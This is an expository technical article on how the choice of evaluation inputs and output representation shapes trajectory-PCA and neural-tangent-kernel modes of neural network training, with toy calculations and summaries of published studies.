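# How the choice of evaluation inputs and output representation shapes the modes found in neural network training

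## What is a function-space mode, and what must be chosen to compute one?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time, usually by gradient descent, so that the network's outputs on example inputs move towards the desired ones. A modern network has millions or billions of weights, so a record of how each one moved is hard to read. Researchers can instead fix a collection of inputs, record the network's outputs on them at many moments of training, and look for the few patterns that account for most of the change in the outputs. Each such pattern is called a function-space mode and has one number for each input, or for each pair of an input and an output. The name comes from treating the network's input-output function as a point in a space of functions, and training as a path through that space.

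There are good reasons to study a network's outputs instead of its weights. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, renumbering the hidden units of a layer rearranges the weights but leaves every output unchanged. Outputs on shared inputs also let us compare networks with different architectures, whose weights don't correspond. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which networks of very different design, with 0.6 million to 50 million weights, followed training paths close to the same few dimensions of prediction space. The mathematics is also easier, because the usual training objectives are convex in the outputs but generally far from convex in the weights (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018, *Neural Tangent Kernel*). *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*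 (Xu, 2026) reports that the leading directions of weight change in small transformers were spread over all the attention heads, yet had a regular pattern over the inputs they affected. Xu's "functional modes" are a different construction from the modes defined here.

Before computing a mode, the analyst has to choose which inputs to use and which numbers to record for each. The resulting mode may reflect these choices rather than a property of the network.

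### From a training run to a table

Take a classifier with $C$ classes. For an input $x$ it produces $C$ raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_C$, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}e^{z_k}}.$$

A language model is a classifier of this kind whose input is text and whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next. The loss on one input is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. For a language model, $y$ is the token that actually came next, and this loss is called the per-token loss.

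A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one training step. Suppose there are $T$ checkpoints and an evaluation set of $N$ fixed inputs on which the analyst records outputs. The records form a table $F$ with $T$ rows, one for each checkpoint, and one column for each output on each input. The table has $NC$ columns if the output representation is the full set of $C$ logits, and $N$ columns if it is the loss. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, built such a table for small transformers that read a series of number pairs and predict the next value. They used 512 fixed sequences with 16 predictions each, which makes 8,192 columns, and stacked the tables of many models on top of one another.

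The running example here is a much smaller run with two inputs, A and B, three classes and three checkpoints. The network learns A early and B late. The correct-class logit goes 0, 3, 6 on A and 0, 0, 2 on B, and every other logit stays at 0.

| Checkpoint | Logit, A | Logit, B | Probability, A | Probability, B | Loss, A | Loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
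| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.333 | 0.095 | 1.099 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.995 | 0.787 | 0.005 | 0.240 |

All six numeric columns refer to the correct class.

### Principal components of the table

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which the rows of a table vary most. In trajectory PCA the rows are checkpoints. The analyst first centres the table over checkpoints, subtracting from each column its own mean over the run, and then computes the singular value decomposition

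$$F=USV^\top .$$

The columns of $V$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Each column is one component, and its entries, called loadings, give how much each input, or input-output pair, contributes to that component. The entries of $US$ are the scores, which give each checkpoint's position along each component. Component $k$ explains a share $s_k^2/\sum_j s_j^2$ of the variance, where the $s_j$ are the singular values on the diagonal of $S$.

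In the toy run, four of the six logit columns never change, so only the two correct-class columns matter. After centring over checkpoints, the sums of products between columns are

$$F^\top F=\begin{pmatrix}18 & 6\\ 6 & 2.67\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 20.07 and 0.60. The first component therefore explains 97.1% of the variance, and its loadings are 0.95 on A and 0.33 on B. An analyst who saw only this would call the run one-dimensional and mostly about A.

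The same procedure on the losses gives

$$F^\top F=\begin{pmatrix}0.737 & 0.339\\ 0.339 & 0.492\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0.975 and 0.254. Now the first component explains 79.3%, with loadings of 0.82 and 0.57, and the second component has grown from about 3% of the variance to about 21%. The apparent timing changes as well. Along the first logit component the network moves 2.84 units between checkpoints 1 and 2 and 3.49 between 2 and 3, so the later interval looks busier; along the first loss component the two moves are 0.82 and 0.57, and the earlier interval does. Nothing about the network differs between these two analyses.

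One can also compute the same components from $FF^\top$, whose entries are the inner products between pairs of rows, instead of $F^\top F$, which compares columns. This is the practical method for large tables. The two matrices share their non-zero eigenvalues, and if $u$ is an eigenvector of $FF^\top$ with non-zero eigenvalue $s^2$, the loadings are $v=F^\top u/s$. In the toy run, $FF^\top$ is a 3 by 3 matrix with eigenvalues 20.07, 0.60 and 0. For a language model with 50,000 tokens and 1,000 recorded positions, the table of logits has 50 million columns, but with 200 checkpoints $FF^\top$ is a 200 by 200 matrix. PCA therefore requires only the inner products between recorded functions, not the columns themselves.

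The tutorial *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* describes a model that learns half of its data and then the other half. It says that PCA of the losses would probably show two large components, since one dimension for each half is enough to describe the run. The number of components is right, but they need not correspond to the halves. If the losses on the two halves go from (1, 1) to (0, 1) to (0, 0), the first component has equal loadings on both halves and explains 75% of the variance. It represents the overall fall in loss. The second component explains the other 25% and represents the difference between the halves. The direction for each half is therefore a combination of both components.

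A component's share of the variance also doesn't show how meaningful it is. The first two components of Carroll and colleagues' joint table explained only 27.5% of the variance, but the second correlated with the difference between two known ways of solving the task, a general one (ridge regression) and one specialised to the tasks in the training set. In the toy run, the component that explains 97% of the variance in the logits reflects little more than the growth of the largest logit.

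### Kernels between inputs

The other common source of modes is a kernel, which can be computed from a single checkpoint. A kernel assigns each pair of inputs a number $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar they are for some purpose. Over $N$ inputs, these numbers form an $N$ by $N$ symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per input, so it is a pattern over the evaluation set, like a column of loadings.

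The kernel that matters most for training is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK. Write $f_i(x)$ for output $i$ of the network on input $x$, and $w_\mu$ for its weights. Then, in the notation of Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*,

$$K_{ij}(x,x')=\sum_\mu \frac{\partial f_i(x)}{\partial w_\mu}\,\frac{\partial f_j(x')}{\partial w_\mu}.$$

A kernel entry is large when a small change in the weights that raises output $i$ on $x$ also raises output $j$ on $x'$. If the network has several outputs, the kernel has four indices, two for inputs and two for outputs, and the analyst must flatten or reduce it before computing eigenvectors.

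The eNTK governs how the outputs move under gradient descent. Collect all outputs into one long vector $f$, and let $J$ be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, so that $K=JJ^\top$. For very small steps the weights move along $-J^\top\nabla_f L$, where $\nabla_f L$ is the derivative of the total loss $L$ with respect to the outputs. The outputs move by $J$ times that, which gives

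$$\frac{df}{dt}=-K\,\nabla_f L .$$

If the loss is half the summed squared error and $K$ stays fixed, the error $r=f-y$ (outputs minus targets) obeys $dr/dt=-Kr$. The error along each eigenvector shrinks independently as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue, so it shrinks fastest along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) shows the eigenvectors for a randomly initialised six-layer network on 50 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The leading ones are low-frequency waves over the interval, and the frequency rises as the eigenvalue falls.

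Jacot and colleagues computed the leading kernel components of 512 handwritten digits and found a first eigenvalue of 0.0457 and a second of 0.00108. They attribute the gap to not subtracting the mean over inputs, which leaves the first component almost constant across digits. Trajectory PCA does centre, but over checkpoints rather than inputs. This removes the average recorded function, but a shift common to all inputs survives if it grew during training.

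### What occurred and what could occur

Trajectory PCA describes variation that took place between the checkpoints. A kernel eigenvector describes sensitivity at a single moment. An identity that appears in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) makes this exact. Let $u$ be a pattern of unit length over inputs and outputs, and let $q=u^\top f$ be the amount of that pattern in the network's current output. Then

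$$u^\top K u=\lVert\nabla_w q\rVert^2 ,$$

so the leading eigenvector is the pattern whose amount responds most strongly to a small change of weights. Whether training ever makes that change is another matter. If the network has no error along a high-eigenvalue pattern, then under squared error and a fixed kernel that pattern never moves, and trajectory PCA will not show it. A pattern with a tiny eigenvalue can dominate the trajectory if the error along it is large and training lasts long enough. Outputs alone do not determine the eNTK either. The toy run has no kernel until someone specifies how the logits depend on weights.

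For a linear model trained on squared error, the two kinds of mode can coincide. The model's output is $w^\top x$ and its gradient with respect to the weights is the input, so the eNTK is the matrix of inner products between inputs and stays the same at every step. In the simplest case, the starting error is proportional to one kernel eigenvector. The outputs then move in a straight line to the target, and trajectory PCA gives a single component equal to that eigenvector. Jacot and colleagues tested this on networks with hidden layers, setting the target to the starting function plus half of the second kernel component. Networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 all deviated from the straight line, though the wider ones deviated less.

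PCA of a linear model's training run generally mixes the kernel's eigenvectors. Suppose two inputs have orthogonal feature vectors, so that each kernel eigenvector involves only one input. At each step, the error halves on one input and falls by a fifth on the other. Starting from (1, 1), the errors go to (0.5, 0.8) and then (0.25, 0.64). PCA of these three checkpoints gives a first component with loadings 0.91 and 0.43 that explains 99.8% of the variance. PCA combines the two inputs because their errors fall together, even though they belong to separate kernel eigenvectors.

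Pooling many runs from random starting weights removes part of this mixing. Mao and colleagues worked out the covariance matrix $P$ that PCA then decomposes, for $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$:

$$P=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}A^t\left(cK+yy^\top\right)A^t-\bar A\,yy^\top\bar A,\qquad A=I-\alpha K .$$

Here $K$ is the kernel matrix divided by the number of inputs, $y$ is the vector of targets, $\bar A$ is the mean of $A^t$ over the steps, and $c$ depends on the spread of the starting weights. The term with $cK$ contains only powers of $K$, so its eigenvectors are those of the kernel, and patterns with larger kernel eigenvalues get more variance. The terms with $yy^\top$ share those eigenvectors only if $y$ is itself an eigenvector, or on average over many targets generated by random linear models. Mao and colleagues also found that when the starting weights are small, the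 target term controls the leading components and the starting weights control the tail, so the components that people plot are the ones least tied to the kernel.

Outside linear models, $K$ also changes during training. Jacot and colleagues saw it grow over 200 steps in networks of width 500 and stay almost fixed at width 10,000, consistent with their proof that it is constant at infinite width. The trained networks that Lin studied are well outside that limit, so an eNTK eigenvector from such a network is specific to the checkpoint at which the gradients were computed.

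### The two choices, written down

Both calculations rest on an inner product between functions. In a form general enough for most of what follows, it is

$$\langle f,g\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\, f(x_i)^\top M_i\, g(x_i).$$

The input weights $\pi_i$ are nonnegative and sum to one, and any input outside the evaluation set has weight zero. The matrix $M_i$ is a metric on outputs that determines how much a change in each output counts and whether changes in different outputs can offset one another. Jacot and colleagues use equal weights $1/N$ and set $M_i$ to the identity matrix. Keeping only the correct-class logit corresponds to an $M_i$ with a single 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and subtracting the mean over classes corresponds to another $M_i$.

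Statisticians have long had this framework. Holmes (2008), in *Multivariate data analysis*, describes a French tradition that defines an analysis by three matrices: the data table, a metric $Q$ on its columns and a matrix $D$ of weights on its rows. For a table of checkpoints, $Q$ has the blocks $\pi_iM_i$ along its diagonal, and both choices enter through it. To carry out the PCA one factors $Q=H^\top H$, replaces the table $F$ by $FH^\top$, and proceeds as before. The row weights $D$ are a third choice, since saving checkpoints more densely early in training gives that period more influence, but here they stay equal. The kernel problem takes the same two ingredients:

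$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\pi_j\,K(x_i,x_j)\,M_j\,v(x_j)=\lambda\,v(x_i).$$

So an eigenvector of the eNTK depends on these choices, as a principal component does, even though the gradients come from the network.

A fixed $M_i$ covers every output representation that is linear in the logits. Probabilities and losses are not, so their metric depends on the current outputs. For example, the loss falls at a rate of $1-p_y$ as the correct-class logit rises. In the toy run, that rate is 0.67 at a logit of 0, 0.09 at a logit of 3 and 0.005 at a logit of 6. The rise from 3 to 6 on input A is half of A's total change in the logit table, but it lowers the loss on A by only 0.09. The late rise from 0 to 2 on input B lowers the loss on B by 0.86.

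## Why do the modes depend on the distribution of evaluation inputs?

In the kernel eigenproblem, the input weights $\pi_j$ appear inside a sum over the evaluation set. If the evaluation set is a large random sample, that sum approximates an integral, and a probability density $p$ over all possible inputs takes the place of the weights. For a network with one output the problem becomes

$$\int k(x,x')\,p(x')\,\phi(x')\,dx'=\lambda\,\phi(x).$$

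The solution $\phi$ is an eigenfunction, which has a value at every input, including inputs outside the sample. The density $p$ determines how much each $x'$ contributes to the average at $x$. It also determines which patterns are orthogonal, because two eigenfunctions with different eigenvalues satisfy $\int\phi_a\phi_b\,p\,dx=0$. Williams and Seeger (2000), in *The Effect of the Input Density Distribution on Kernel-Based Classifiers*, derived the equation for support vector machines and Gaussian process predictors, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples.

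To get from the integral to something computable, draw $n$ inputs from $p$, replace the integral by an average over them, and require equality only at the sampled inputs:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}k(x_i,x_j)\,v_j=\lambda\,v_i .$$

This is the ordinary eigenproblem for the kernel matrix divided by $n$. Williams and Seeger showed that its eigenvalues and eigenvectors converge to those of the integral equation as $n$ grows. Anyone who takes the eigenvectors of a plain kernel matrix is therefore already using the density the inputs were drawn from.

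If the inputs have unequal weights, the matrix to decompose is $K\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)$, which is generally not symmetric. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard substitution to make it symmetric. With $D=\mathrm{diag}(\pi)$ and $g=D^{1/2}v$, the problem becomes $D^{1/2}KD^{1/2}g=\lambda g$. The eigenvalues stay the same, but the eigenvectors are now $g$, so we have to divide each entry by $\sqrt{\pi_i}$ to recover the eigenfunction. Without this division, a heavily weighted input will look important merely because of its weight.

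### Two clusters under one kernel

Suppose the inputs fall into two clusters. The kernel is 1 for two inputs in the same cluster and 0.2 for inputs in different clusters. Every eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue is then constant on each cluster, so two numbers describe it. All three rows below use this kernel.

| Shares of clusters 1 and 2 | First eigenvalue | First eigenfunction | Second eigenvalue | Second eigenfunction |
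|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.81 | (1, 0.26) | 0.19 | (−0.07, 1) |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.60 | (1, 1) | 0.40 | (1, −1) |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.81 | (0.26, 1) | 0.19 | (1, −0.07) |

The larger cluster dominates the first eigenfunction, so swapping the cluster sizes changes which cluster dominates. With equal clusters, the first eigenfunction is a shift common to all inputs and the second is the difference between the clusters. For the same network at the same checkpoint, an analyst with the unequal sample would report a separate mode for each cluster, while one with the balanced sample would report a general mode and a contrast. If the similarity between clusters were 0 instead of 0.2, unequal cluster sizes would change only the eigenvalues and their order.

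### Repeating an input

Trajectory PCA is sensitive to the same choice. In the toy run, the first component of the logits had loadings of 0.95 on input A and 0.33 on input B. Suppose the evaluation set contains four copies of B. The matrix $FF^\top$ is a sum with one term $cc^\top$ for each column $c$ of the table, so four identical columns contribute $4cc^\top$. A single column multiplied by 2 contributes exactly the same. Four copies of an input are thus equivalent to one copy with four times the weight. For A and the rescaled B,

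$$F^\top F=\begin{pmatrix}18 & 12\\ 12 & 10.67\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 26.88 and 1.79. The first component now explains 93.8% of the variance instead of 97.1%, and its loadings are 0.80 on A and 0.59 on B. With four actual copies, each has a loading of 0.30, and the square root of the sum of their squares is again 0.59.

Most of that rise is due to the number of copies. The ratio of the per-input loading on B to that on A rose only from 0.34 to 0.37 after the copying. So anyone who adds up loadings by category to find out what a component is "about" also has to look at how many inputs each category had.

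### The density that governs training

For a question about learning speed, one density has a special status. If a network trains on half the mean squared error over inputs with density $p_{\text{train}}$, the earlier equation for a fixed kernel, $dr/dt=-Kr$, becomes

$$\frac{dr(x)}{dt}=-\int k(x,x')\,p_{\text{train}}(x')\,r(x')\,dx' .$$

Errors along the eigenfunctions for $p_{\text{train}}$ still shrink independently, but errors along another density's eigenfunctions generally do not. Take the two clusters again, with training shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and an error of 1 on every input. In the modes of a balanced evaluation set, this error is purely a common shift, with no contrast between clusters. But it starts to fall at a rate of 0.84 on cluster 1 and 0.36 on cluster 2, so a contrast appears immediately. The balanced modes still describe how sensitive the outputs are over a balanced set,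 but their eigenvalues are no longer the rates at which errors shrink.

Basri and colleagues worked out what a non-uniform training density does when the inputs lie on a circle. They took the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer network in which only the first layer trains, and a density that is constant on each of several arcs. The eigenfunctions then satisfy

$$\phi''(x)=-\frac{p(x)}{\pi\lambda}\,\phi(x),$$

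where $\pi$ is the ordinary constant. This is the equation of a wave whose frequency at $x$ is $\sqrt{p(x)/\pi\lambda}$. With a uniform density the solutions are plain sine waves, much like the ones that *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* shows for evenly spaced points. With densities in the ratio 1:2:4, one and the same eigenfunction oscillates 1.41 times as fast on the middle arc as on the sparsest one, and twice as fast on the densest.

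A target with the same frequency everywhere, $\cos(\kappa x)$, therefore matches a different eigenfunction on each arc. The eigenfunction matched on the sparsest arc has the smallest eigenvalue, so the network learns that arc last. Basri and colleagues proved that the number of training steps grows at most like $\kappa^2/p^*$, up to logarithmic factors, where $p^*$ is the lowest density. When they trained a network on three arcs with densities 1:2:4, it learned the denser arcs faster, with median speed ratios of 1:1.96:3.89. Speed tracked density less closely on a sphere with one hemisphere denser than the other, where density ratios of 2, 3 and 4 gave speed ratios of 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. They attributed the shortfall to sensitivity to sampling.

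The inputs also affect how many modes appear to matter. Mao and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix drop sharply after the first few for image pixels, text embeddings and spectrograms of bird sounds. That matrix is the kernel in their linear models, and when its eigenvalues decay faster, the first few principal components capture more of the variance of the training runs. Having only a few strong components can therefore reflect redundancy among the inputs rather than a limit on what the network could compute.

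### Shortcut features as leading eigenfunctions

Real training sets often have clusters of very unequal size. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the density-weighted eigenproblem to explain shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training set but not elsewhere. For example, 95% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training images stand in front of water, so a network can classify most of them from the background alone.

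Their theory covers linear networks, whose kernel is proportional to the inner product of two inputs. The data come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, where cluster $k$ has share $\pi_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction. The eigenfunctions are projections of the input onto fixed directions. If the cluster means are orthogonal, the eigenvalue for the direction of $\mu_k$ is

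$$\lambda_k=\sum_j\pi_j\sigma_j^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 .$$

Two clusters with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, means of length 1 and variances of 0.1 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.3, so the network learns the larger cluster's direction three times as fast. Swapping the shares swaps the eigenvalues. But the length of the mean also matters. If the smaller cluster's mean had length 3, its eigenvalue would be 1.9 and the network would learn its direction first. Lim and colleagues restrict their claim to clusters whose means have comparable lengths.

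They also derive how strongly each direction affects the output once training with squared error has converged. For orthogonal means and labels of 1 and −1, the size of the coefficient is $\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert/\lambda_k$. In the example with means of length 1, this is 0.89 for the larger cluster and 0.67 for the smaller. With variances of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the coefficients would be 0.999 and 0.995, so the larger cluster's advantage after training nearly disappears when the inputs within each cluster are close together.

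To test the idea on nonlinear networks, Lim and colleagues defined the availability of a labelling. Write the labels as a vector $g$ with entries of 1 and −1. Its availability is

$$\frac{g^\top Kg}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

where $K$ is the eNTK and $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Availability is high when the labelling lies along the leading eigenvectors. They trained a ResNet-18, an image classifier that had already trained on the ImageNet photographs, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of portraits with hair colour as the label. They then compared the availability of the true labels with that of "shortcut labels", which they assigned by hand after looking at the network's test predictions.

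After 1,000 updates with cross-entropy loss, the shortcut labels led by 0.020 ± 0.016 on CelebA over five runs. The lead was much clearer, at 0.098 ± 0.013, for a two-layer network on digits whose colour almost perfectly predicts the label. On Waterbirds the lead was 0.015 with a printed spread of 0.045, three times the mean. The spread may be a misprint, since all the other figures have four decimals. With squared error, the lead was 0.018 ± 0.008.

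The evaluation set makes this comparison hard. Lim and colleagues computed the eNTK on 500 random training images. They report a match between shortcut and true labels in the training data of 0.987 for Waterbirds and 0.991 for CelebA. If these numbers are shares of images, as the corresponding values for the digits suggest, only about half a dozen of the 500 images distinguish the two labellings. Lim and colleagues attribute the variation in availability between runs to the random choice of images. Including more images on which the labels disagree would make the comparison steadier, but the theory requires the kernel to weight images as the training distribution does, and it would no longer do so.

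One of their experiments shows that cluster sizes aren't the whole explanation. In a set of cat and dog images, 95% of the cats were dark and 95% of the dogs were light. The colour-based shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels for an untrained ResNet-18, but the order was reversed for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which contains cats and dogs. The training images had the same proportions in both cases, so the difference came from the kernel.

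### When training and evaluation inputs differ

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived how prediction error changes when the test density $\tilde p$ differs from the training density. They expand the target in the eigenfunctions for the training density. The test error then depends on the overlap matrix

$$O_{ab}=\int\tilde p(x)\,\phi_a(x)\,\phi_b(x)\,dx ,$$

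where each $\phi_a$ has a mean square of 1 under the training density. If the two densities are equal, $O$ is the identity matrix, and the errors along different eigenfunctions simply add. In the two-cluster example, with training shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and equal test shares,

$$O=\begin{pmatrix}0.66 & 0.24\\ 0.24 & 2.47\end{pmatrix}.$$

An error along the second eigenfunction, which mostly concerns the small cluster, counts about two and a half times as much on the balanced test set as on the training distribution. Because the off-diagonal entries are nonzero, errors along the two eigenfunctions can also reinforce or offset each other.

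Canatar and colleagues tried this on 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines. They kept the kernel and the training distribution fixed and changed only the probability of each image at test time, first to lower the predicted error and then to raise it. Both changes had the intended effect, and the errors of networks with 2,000 units per layer followed the predicted curves. Images with a high probability in one case tended to have a low probability in the other. The theory uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics and applies to neural networks only while their kernel stays nearly constant. Still, changing only the probabilities of the evaluation images can make the same fitted function look better or worse.

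### Changing the weights, and extending a mode to new inputs

An analyst who has inputs from a density $q$ but wants the modes for a density $p$ can correct with importance weights, $\pi_i\propto p(x_i)/q(x_i)$. In trajectory PCA, this means multiplying each input's columns by $\sqrt{\pi_i}$. The analyst can reuse the recorded network outputs, so trying several weightings takes little extra work.

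The correction loses precision, however. Suppose a sample has 900 passages of prose and 100 of computer code, and the analyst wants equal total weight on each type. Each code passage then needs nine times the weight of a prose passage. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum\pi_i)^2/\sum\pi_i^2$, the 1,000 weighted passages are equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones. Weighting also can't correct for a type of input that is missing from the sample.

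Weights can also correct for uneven spacing. A quadrature rule approximates an integral by a weighted sum over chosen points, typically with more weight on points that have few neighbours. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) uses a data-dependent quadrature rule to prove that networks still learn low frequencies first when the training inputs are unevenly distributed.

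A kernel eigenvector has entries only for the evaluation set, but the eigenproblem itself shows how to extend it. Dividing by the eigenvalue gives a value at any new input $x$, a method known as the Nyström extension:

$$\phi(x)=\frac1\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{N}\pi_j\,k(x,x_j)\,v_j .$$

The division amplifies errors in the kernel when $\lambda$ is small, so the leading modes extend more reliably than the later ones.

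Trajectory PCA modes can also be extended to a new input. We record the network's output on that input at the same checkpoints, centre the resulting column over checkpoints, and apply the earlier formula for loadings, $v=F^\top u/s$, to that column alone. In the original toy run, an input whose correct-class logit goes 0, 1, 2 gets a loading of 0.32 on the first component, while one whose logit goes 0, 2, 0 gets −0.02. The second input changed by as much as B did, but its logit rose and then fell, which didn't happen for any input in the evaluation set. Extending a mode can show where else its pattern occurs, but it can't reveal a pattern that the original inputs lack.

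### How many modes can the inputs reveal?

Adding or removing inputs can change the number of non-zero eigenvalues. Reweighting them changes the size and shape of the modes but not this number, as long as every input's weight stays positive. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) studies this number. For a fixed batch of inputs, the batch functional dimension is the rank of the matrix of output derivatives with respect to the network's weights, which equals the rank of the eNTK on the batch. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) describes it as the local number of effective trainable parameters for that batch. The rank can't exceed the number of inputs times the number of outputs. The functional dimension of the network is the largest batch functional dimension over all finite batches.

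One of Grigsby and colleagues' examples shows the dependence on inputs. The network has one input, two hidden ReLU units (which output zero whenever their input is negative), one output and seven parameters. At the parameter setting they choose, its graph is flat on the left, then rises, then rises more steeply. Five numbers describe this function, so its functional dimension is 5. If we compute the eNTK only at inputs on the flat left part, it has one non-zero eigenvalue however many inputs the batch contains, because both hidden units are inactive there and only the output bias affects the result. Inputs on the middle part alone give two non-zero eigenvalues. To reach five, the batch needs at least one input on the left part and two on each of the others.

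*Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) reports a similar gap in networks trained to classify handwritten digits. The batch functional dimension on the digits fell during training, while the maximum over all possible inputs stayed close to the number of parameters. The experiments also suggest that corrupted or highly random inputs can reach the maximum. A researcher who measured the dimension only on digits could conclude that training had made the network simpler, but that conclusion wouldn't extend to every possible input. Another who measured it on noise might see no change.

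### Why no set of inputs is neutral

Whether a distribution is uniform depends on how one describes the inputs, so choosing a uniform distribution is not neutral. For example, squares with evenly spaced side lengths do not have evenly spaced areas. Text has no obvious scale to be uniform on. Giving equal weight to each token, each document or each language produces three different densities. Giving equal weight to each category, as in a balanced sample of text that Lin used, requires a list of categories. If someone splits "code" into two programming languages and gives each the weight of a full category, code as a whole gets twice the weight of any other category.

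The training distribution is the right choice for finding which errors gradient descent removes fastest, but a poor one for detecting changes in rare inputs. If a category makes up 1% of the evaluation set, its outputs must vary about ten times as much per input as everything else to contribute the same variance. Weighting categories equally fixes this and suits questions such as whether the network learned code and prose at different times, but the shares of variance then no longer describe a typical training input.

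When an evaluation input comes from outside the training distribution, no training example gives a target for it, so the network's output there changes only because the kernel connects that input to training inputs. Such inputs can reveal what a change in the network affected. For instance, photographs of waterbirds on land show whether a change concerned the bird or the background, which ordinary training images barely reveal. Carroll and colleagues' components also depend on the choice of inputs, since they describe variation over the 512 sequences they recorded, and another set of sequences could rank the same changes differently.

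## How many inputs does PCA of a training run need, and of what kind?

Carroll and colleagues tested part of this directly by recomputing their components with fewer sequences and with differently spaced checkpoints. Their task has two known solutions, so they could also compare the components with functions whose exact form is known, which isn't possible with ordinary text. However, their inputs were much more alike than text is, which limits what their tests show.

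### Regression from examples in the prompt

In in-context linear regression, each sequence has a hidden task, a vector $t$ of eight numbers, and consists of 16 pairs $(x_k, y_k)$. Each input $x_k$ is eight random numbers, and its label $y_k$ is the inner product $t\cdot x_k$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2=0.125$. The transformer must predict each $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the previous $k-1$ pairs. Its weights stay fixed while it reads, so it has to work out the task from those earlier pairs.

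Carroll and colleagues trained 24 models that differed only in how many tasks their training data contained. They drew one list of random tasks and gave 23 of the models the first $M$ tasks, with $M$ ranging from 1 to 32,768. The first task on the list is therefore in all 23 task sets. The last model got a new task for every sequence. All 24 models had 2.65 million weights, started from the same initial weights and trained for 150,000 steps.

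Two formulas describe what a well-trained model might compute. Both estimate the task from the earlier pairs and then predict $\hat t\cdot x_k$. Ridge regression, the best predictor when every sequence has a fresh task, uses

$$\hat t=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs and $Y$ lists their labels. The best predictor for a finite set of tasks is an average over the memorised tasks, weighted by how well each one fits the earlier pairs:

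$$\hat t=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m t_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m},\qquad w_m=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j-t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

When the task belongs to the memorised set, the two formulas disagree early in the sequence and nearly agree later. For example, suppose each task is a single number, the memorised tasks are 1 and −1, and the first pair is $x=1$, $y=0.5$. Ridge estimates the task as 0.44, while the memorising predictor estimates 0.999 because −1 fits the pair badly. After ten pairs with $x=1$ and an average label of 0.95, ridge estimates 0.94 and the memorising predictor 1.00.

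### What the components followed

All 512 evaluation sequences were new and came from the first task on the list, the only task that every finite training set contained. The models shared one table, so each column had to refer to the same input for all of them. With 2,203 checkpoints for each of 24 models, the stacked table had 52,872 rows. Carroll and colleagues left the two ideal predictors out of the table and projected them onto the components afterwards, so these known solutions could serve as reference points without influencing the components.

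The first component followed each model's loss on the evaluation task, and Carroll and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how far training has progressed. The second followed the contrast between ridge and memorisation. Models with up to 128 tasks ended near the memorising predictor, and models with 362 or more ended near ridge. Models with 16 to 128 tasks first moved towards ridge and then turned away. For example, the model with 64 tasks had its lowest loss on new tasks at step 9,200, about when its second-component curve turned. This agreement with a separate measurement matters because PCA of a random walk also produces curves with turning points.

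To find which positions contributed most to each component, Carroll and colleagues averaged the absolute loadings at each position over the 512 sequences. Positions 3, 4 and 5 contributed most to the second component, positions 1 and 2 to the third, and later positions to the fourth. This fits the formulas, since a memorised list of tasks helps a lot when there are no pairs to infer a task from, or too few to determine its eight numbers. Because the averages discard the signs of the loadings, they don't show whether predictions at those positions rise or fall together.

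If Carroll and colleagues had recorded only the last prediction of each sequence, the contrast between ridge and memorisation would have been much weaker. The transformers would have learned the same things, but the evaluation set would hardly have included the positions where the difference shows. For this reason, they call the use of all 16 positions an important design choice. Longer sequences would also have weakened the contrast, because positions 3 to 5 make up 19% of the columns at length 16 but would make up only 0.3% at length 1,024.

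### How many sequences were enough

Carroll and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1, 4, 16 and 128 sequences. In the main text, they call the results insensitive to the number of sequences from 16 upwards. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they describe the curves for 16 sequences as "already somewhat resembling" those for 512 and report relative stability from 16 on. Their evidence is plotted curves for the first four components, with no numerical measure of agreement. Each smaller set was part of the next larger one, which guarantees some of the agreement.

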